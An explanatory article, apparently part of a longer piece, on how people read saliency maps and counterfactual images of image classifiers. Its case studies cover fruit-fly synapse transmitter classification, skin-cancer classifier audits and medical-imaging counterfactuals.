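P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | k, x) P(k | x)

Here x is the photograph, e is the saliency map and c is one of the two labels, with the sum running over both labels k. P(c | x) is how likely people think the label is before they see the map. The term p(e | c, x) measures how well the map fits the label, and depends on the similarity between the map and people's own outline for that label:

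p(e | c, x) = λ exp(−λ(1 − similarity))

The number λ sets how quickly the fit falls as the two become less alike. The theory's predictions for individual photographs correlated strongly (0.86) with people's answers. Replacing the similarity measure or the exponential formula with a less psychologically plausible one made the predictions worse.

Suppose a visitor sees an alligator on sand and is 80% sure that the classifier labelled it "alligator". The classifier actually labelled it "crocodile" because of the sand, and an accurate saliency map highlights the sand. The visitor would have outlined the snout for either label, so the map is equally unlike both outlines. On this theory, the map therefore gives the visitor no evidence about which label the classifier chose, and the visitor stays 80% sure of the wrong one.

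A map changes people's minds when it resembles their explanation for one label more than their explanation for the other. Suppose the map highlights teeth, and its similarity is 0.6 to the visitor's outline for "crocodile" and 0.2 to the one for "alligator". If λ is 5, the map fits "crocodile" about 7.4 times as well, and the visitor's confidence in "alligator" falls from 80% to 35%.

Yang and colleagues therefore expected people to be bad at predicting the classifier's output when it is wrong, and expected good explanations to help most in those cases. These cases also matter most to an engineer looking for faults.

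People also create different counterfactuals from those most algorithms produce. In 2023, Delaney and colleagues compared human and machine explanations of misclassified images. They found that people made larger, meaningful changes that brought the image closer to a typical member of the other class, rather than the smallest edit that would correct the label. Someone asked to turn an alligator into a crocodile would probably draw a typical crocodile's snout, while an algorithm might narrow the snout only slightly. The smaller edit gives a better idea of where the classifier changes its answer, though the larger one may look more convincing.

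### Why a snout explanation is easy to accept

Yang and colleagues tested saliency maps, but the same reasoning may apply to edited photographs. Suppose a visitor thinks there is an 80% chance that the classifier relies on snouts and a 20% chance that it relies on riverbanks. An edited picture shows a narrower snout on a sandier bank, and the classifier labels it a crocodile. This result is equally likely under both theories, so the visitor should remain 80% sure that the classifier relies on snouts.

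A visitor who expects the snout to matter may not notice the bank. They would then think the result likely if the classifier uses snouts, say 90%, and unlikely if it uses banks, say 10%. Bayes' rule now gives

0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.97

The visitor becomes 97% sure about the snout, although the picture gives no more evidence for the snout than for the bank. The numbers are invented, but the same error would occur with other numbers, because the visitor counts a change that fits their belief and misses one that doesn't. People had no such prior belief about Peeky and Stretchy, so that experiment may understate the problem for familiar animals.

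A picture with the original snout and the new bank would help distinguish whether the classifier relies on the snout or the bank. A visitor might think the classifier has a 5% chance of labeling this picture "crocodile" too if it relies on the snout, and a 90% chance if it relies on the bank. If it does give that label, the visitor should become only 18% sure that it relies on the snout. An explanation for someone who already believes the classifier relies on the snout should therefore include this picture and point out that the snout has not changed.

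## What doctors and biologists have learned from counterfactual images

Anyone checking an explanation of the alligator photograph already knows to look at the snout and teeth. Doctors and biologists also use counterfactual images when nobody yet knows what separates the classes. The explanation may reveal something new about a disease or a cell, but its errors may go unnoticed at first.

Researchers in these fields tend to generate many pairs of images, ask experts to name what differs within the pairs, and then test the named difference on real images. They often complete only part of the testing, so many of the proposed differences are still hypotheses.

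### Reading a neurotransmitter from a synapse

Neurons pass signals at contact points called synapses, usually by releasing a chemical called a neurotransmitter. An electron microscope shows the structure of a synapse but not which chemical it releases. In fruit flies, experts can't reliably identify the neurotransmitter from the images, and molecular experiments can take weeks for each type of neuron.

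Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a convolutional network to predict which of six transmitters a synapse uses. Its input was a small three-dimensional image block centred on the synapse. The labels came from neuron types whose transmitter was known from earlier experiments. On neurons held out from training, all from one fly's brain, the classifier averaged 87% accuracy for single synapses. Combining the predictions for all of a neuron's synapses by vote raised accuracy to 94%.

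The classifier might have done this by recognising the brain region, as a reptile classifier might recognise the riverbank. So the researchers trained it on some regions and tested it on others, and its accuracy remained high.

Ordinary heat maps did not show what the classifier was using, because the highlighted areas were too large and variable to interpret. The researchers suspected that the maps also picked up irrelevant features, such as the orientation of the synapse. They instead used pairs of images made with a CycleGAN, a GAN that learns to translate images of one class into another and back. It could turn an image of a real synapse that releases the transmitter GABA into an acetylcholine version with the same orientation. They kept a pair only if the classifier assigned the real image to its original class and the translated image to the new one.

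A CycleGAN learns without the classifier, so it may also change things the classifier ignores. To find the changes that matter, the researchers used a heat map that compares the two images, which Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) had introduced in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*. In its simplest form, the value for each pixel is

| (x_C − x_R) · ∂f/∂x |

Here x_R and x_C are the pixel's values in the real and translated images. ∂f/∂x is how fast the foil class's score changes with that pixel, measured at the translated image. A pixel that is the same in both images gets a value of zero, even if the classifier responds strongly to it.

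The 2021 study tested the maps by copying the highlighted part of the real image back into the translated one. If that part contains what separates the classes, the score for the original class should recover. The study averaged this recovery over copied areas of every size, so a map does well if a small area restores most of the class score. On synapses, the best map made from two images scored 0.79, compared with 0.61 for the best ordinary heat map and 0.41 for a random one. Subtracting one image from the other scored 0.63.

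### Checking the differences on real synapses

Using the new maps to see where to look, the researchers compared the paired images by hand and found at least one difference between every two transmitters. They kept a difference only if it appeared in both directions. For example, changing an image from GABA to acetylcholine brightened the synaptic cleft, the gap between the neurons, and the reverse change darkened it. Some differences were smaller than a pixel and would have been nearly impossible to notice in unpaired images.

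Annotators then outlined three structures in 222 real images of synapses that release acetylcholine, GABA or glutamate. These were the clefts, the vesicles (small sacs that hold the transmitter) and the T-bars (T-shaped structures where the vesicles gather). The annotators did not know which transmitter the classifier had predicted. Their measurements supported the proposed differences:

- Acetylcholine synapses have brighter clefts than GABA and glutamate synapses.
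- Glutamate synapses have larger vesicles than GABA synapses.
- Glutamate synapses have darker T-bars than acetylcholine synapses.

This is good evidence that these differences are not artifacts of the generator. But the check covered only three of the 15 possible pairs of the six transmitters, and none of the proposed differences involving dopamine, serotonin or octopamine. The images also came from a single fly.

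The evidence on vesicle size may be weaker than its p-value of at most 0.001 suggests. The test treated 2,535 vesicles as separate observations, but they came from no more than 137 synapses, and vesicles in the same synapse may resemble one another.

### A mistake that may reveal something about the cells

The classifier labels most synapses of Kenyon cells, which help the fly process smells, as dopamine synapses, but these cells release acetylcholine. Funke Lab investigated this error in *What's in a QuAC?* using a newer method, QuAC. It copies only the important region of a generated image into the real one, which removes unnecessary changes elsewhere.

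The researchers looked for changes to images of Kenyon cell synapses that would correct the classifier's label from dopamine to acetylcholine, and annotated 100 of the highest-scoring explanations. Three of the common changes matched differences they had already found between correctly labelled dopamine and acetylcholine synapses. Kenyon cell synapses may therefore really look like dopamine synapses, much as a mugger crocodile looks like an alligator.

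Some of this overlap is expected, because the generator has learned to turn dopamine synapses into acetylcholine ones and may make similar changes to any image. A test without the generator would be more convincing. One feature the researchers noticed was the length of the cleft, and in flies a longer cleft goes with more receiving neurons. Funke Lab proposes counting these neurons in the existing wiring diagram of the fly brain but does not report a result.

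### Auditing five skin-cancer classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five classifiers that separate melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks that look like it (*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, 2023). Two came from smartphone apps, and a later version of a third had approval for use in Europe.

The researchers generated images with a modified form of progressive exaggeration. In the original method, the discriminator compares each generated image with real images that receive the requested score. This can encourage the generator to copy features that are common in those images but don't affect the classifier. In the new version, the discriminator judges only whether the image looks real.

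For each photograph, the researchers generated one version that the classifier labelled benign and another that it labelled malignant. They compared these two versions with each other instead of with the original, so that marks the generator adds to every image would not look like meaningful differences.

Two dermatologists independently examined 960 pairs of images, made from 192 photographs for each classifier. They did not know which image in a pair the classifier had labeled malignant. They first described the differences in their own words, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into a list that the dermatologists used for the remaining pairs. Twenty pairs took about 30 minutes, so all 960 would take one dermatologist about 24 hours.

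Darker pigmentation of the mark was the most common difference for every classifier. It usually pushed the prediction towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. More colours in the mark usually had the same effect, and some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment patterns.

The dermatologists also noticed changes in hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and the pinkness of the whole image. They found these spurious cues more easily because they had not restricted themselves to textbook signs. Other features, such as brown spots on the surrounding skin, were harder to judge. These spots are not in established guidelines for diagnosing melanoma, but they may indicate past sun exposure, which is a risk factor.

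The dermatologists may have missed subtle changes, so how often they noted a difference does not show how strongly it affected a classifier. Agreement with the dermatologists was also not a guide to accuracy. Scanoma, one of the smartphone apps, agreed with them most often about which image looked malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate.

### Changing the colour of real photographs

DeGrave and colleagues could test only one feature, pinkness, directly on real images. They shifted the colour of 20,260 photographs with a fixed formula rather than a generator. Pinker images received more benign predictions from the classifier DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma, consistent with the counterfactuals. The largest change in a classifier's output was 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1.

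This confirms that lighting or camera settings can affect these classifiers. The researchers could not reliably add or remove most other features, such as an irregular pigment pattern, separately, so the evidence that those features affect the classifiers still depends on generated images.

The skin around the mark was often darker in the malignant version, especially for a classifier trained only on photographs of light skin. The generator may have been reproducing a darker skin tone, poorer lighting or both. Either would be a concern, because cameras are often designed to favour accurate colours on light skin. The dermatologists could not tell from the images which explanation was correct, and a developer would need to know in order to fix the problem.

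### Known signs as a test of the method

Researchers can check whether a method finds a known difference before trusting it to find an unknown one. Singla and colleagues did this by applying progressive exaggeration to chest X-rays. Fluid around the lungs and fluid inside them can both affect the lower part of the lung, so a heat map of that area may not distinguish the two. In the images generated for fluid around the lungs, the fluid's characteristic curved upper edge appeared as the classifier's score rose.

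The researchers also compared real and generated images using features that doctors already use, and the changes agreed with clinical measurements of the disease. This shows that the edits make medical sense. It is weaker evidence about which features the classifier uses, because the generator may change several features together.

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) examined both known and unknown signs. They trained classifiers for eight tasks on photographs of the eye, images of the retina and chest X-rays. Some tasks were familiar to doctors, such as finding cataracts, while others used images in ways doctors normally don't, such as estimating blood sugar from a photograph of the outside of the eye.

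They used StylEx to generate the changes, and a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists discussed what each one showed and why it might affect the prediction.

| Change in the image | Prediction it makes more likely | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Spokes in the lens of the eye | Cataract | Known sign |
| Wider veins in the retina | Smoker | Known association |
| Thicker eyeliner | Low haemoglobin | Probably reflects the patient's sex |
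| Paler edge of the eyelid | High blood sugar | Possibly changes in the eyelid's oil glands |

Thicker eyeliner also raised the classifier's prediction that the patient was female, and low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. Eyeliner could therefore help predict low haemoglobin without being a medical sign of it. In chest X-rays, image exposure affected whether the classifier predicted an abnormality. The panel suggested this was because hospitals often use portable machines for sicker patients, and these machines produce images of more variable quality.

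### When experts can explain a result either way

The pale eyelid may be the most interesting finding in the table, but also the least certain. The panel's suggestion is plausible because earlier research had linked diabetes to disease of the eyelid's oil glands. Lang and colleagues did not test whether the glands were responsible, and they warn against using the eyelid alone to screen patients.

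Another result shows why a plausible interpretation isn't enough. A pale ring around the cornea made the classifier less likely to predict high blood sugar, even though the ring is more common in older people and blood sugar tends to rise with age. The panel suggested that the screening programme had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, leaving a healthier group of older people in the data.

This may be correct, but the panel could have explained the opposite result just as easily. When experts come up with an explanation after seeing the images, they need to test it with a prediction that could turn out to be false. Here, the researchers could check whether older patients who stayed in the programme had lower blood sugar than those who left.

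Sometimes an animation made a change easy to see, but the experts could neither describe it clearly nor explain it.

### Two different tests on real images

More recent medical research uses diffusion models. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) applies them to images of the retina and suggests using the results to train doctors and educate patients. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (2026) presents a similar tool, MoPaDi, for microscope images of cancer tissue. More realistic images may help experts name a difference, but the difference still needs testing on real images.

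The synapse and skin studies established different kinds of fact. Measuring real synapses showed that the clefts differ between transmitters, but not that the classifier uses this difference. The skin classifiers do respond to pinkness, as changing the colour of real photographs showed, but that test did not establish whether melanomas are pinker than harmless marks.

A thorough study of the pale eyelid would include both tests. Annotators could measure how pale the eyelids are in new photographs without knowing each patient's blood sugar. The researchers could also lighten only the edge of the eyelid in real photographs and record the classifier's predictions. If the measured paleness doesn't vary with blood sugar but the edits change the predictions, the classifier is probably relying on a quirk of its training data. If the measured paleness does vary with blood sugar but the edits have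 no effect, paleness may be a real sign of high blood sugar that this classifier doesn't use.

The new photographs should come from a different clinic. Patients from the same screening programme could show the same pattern only because the programme selected them in the same way.
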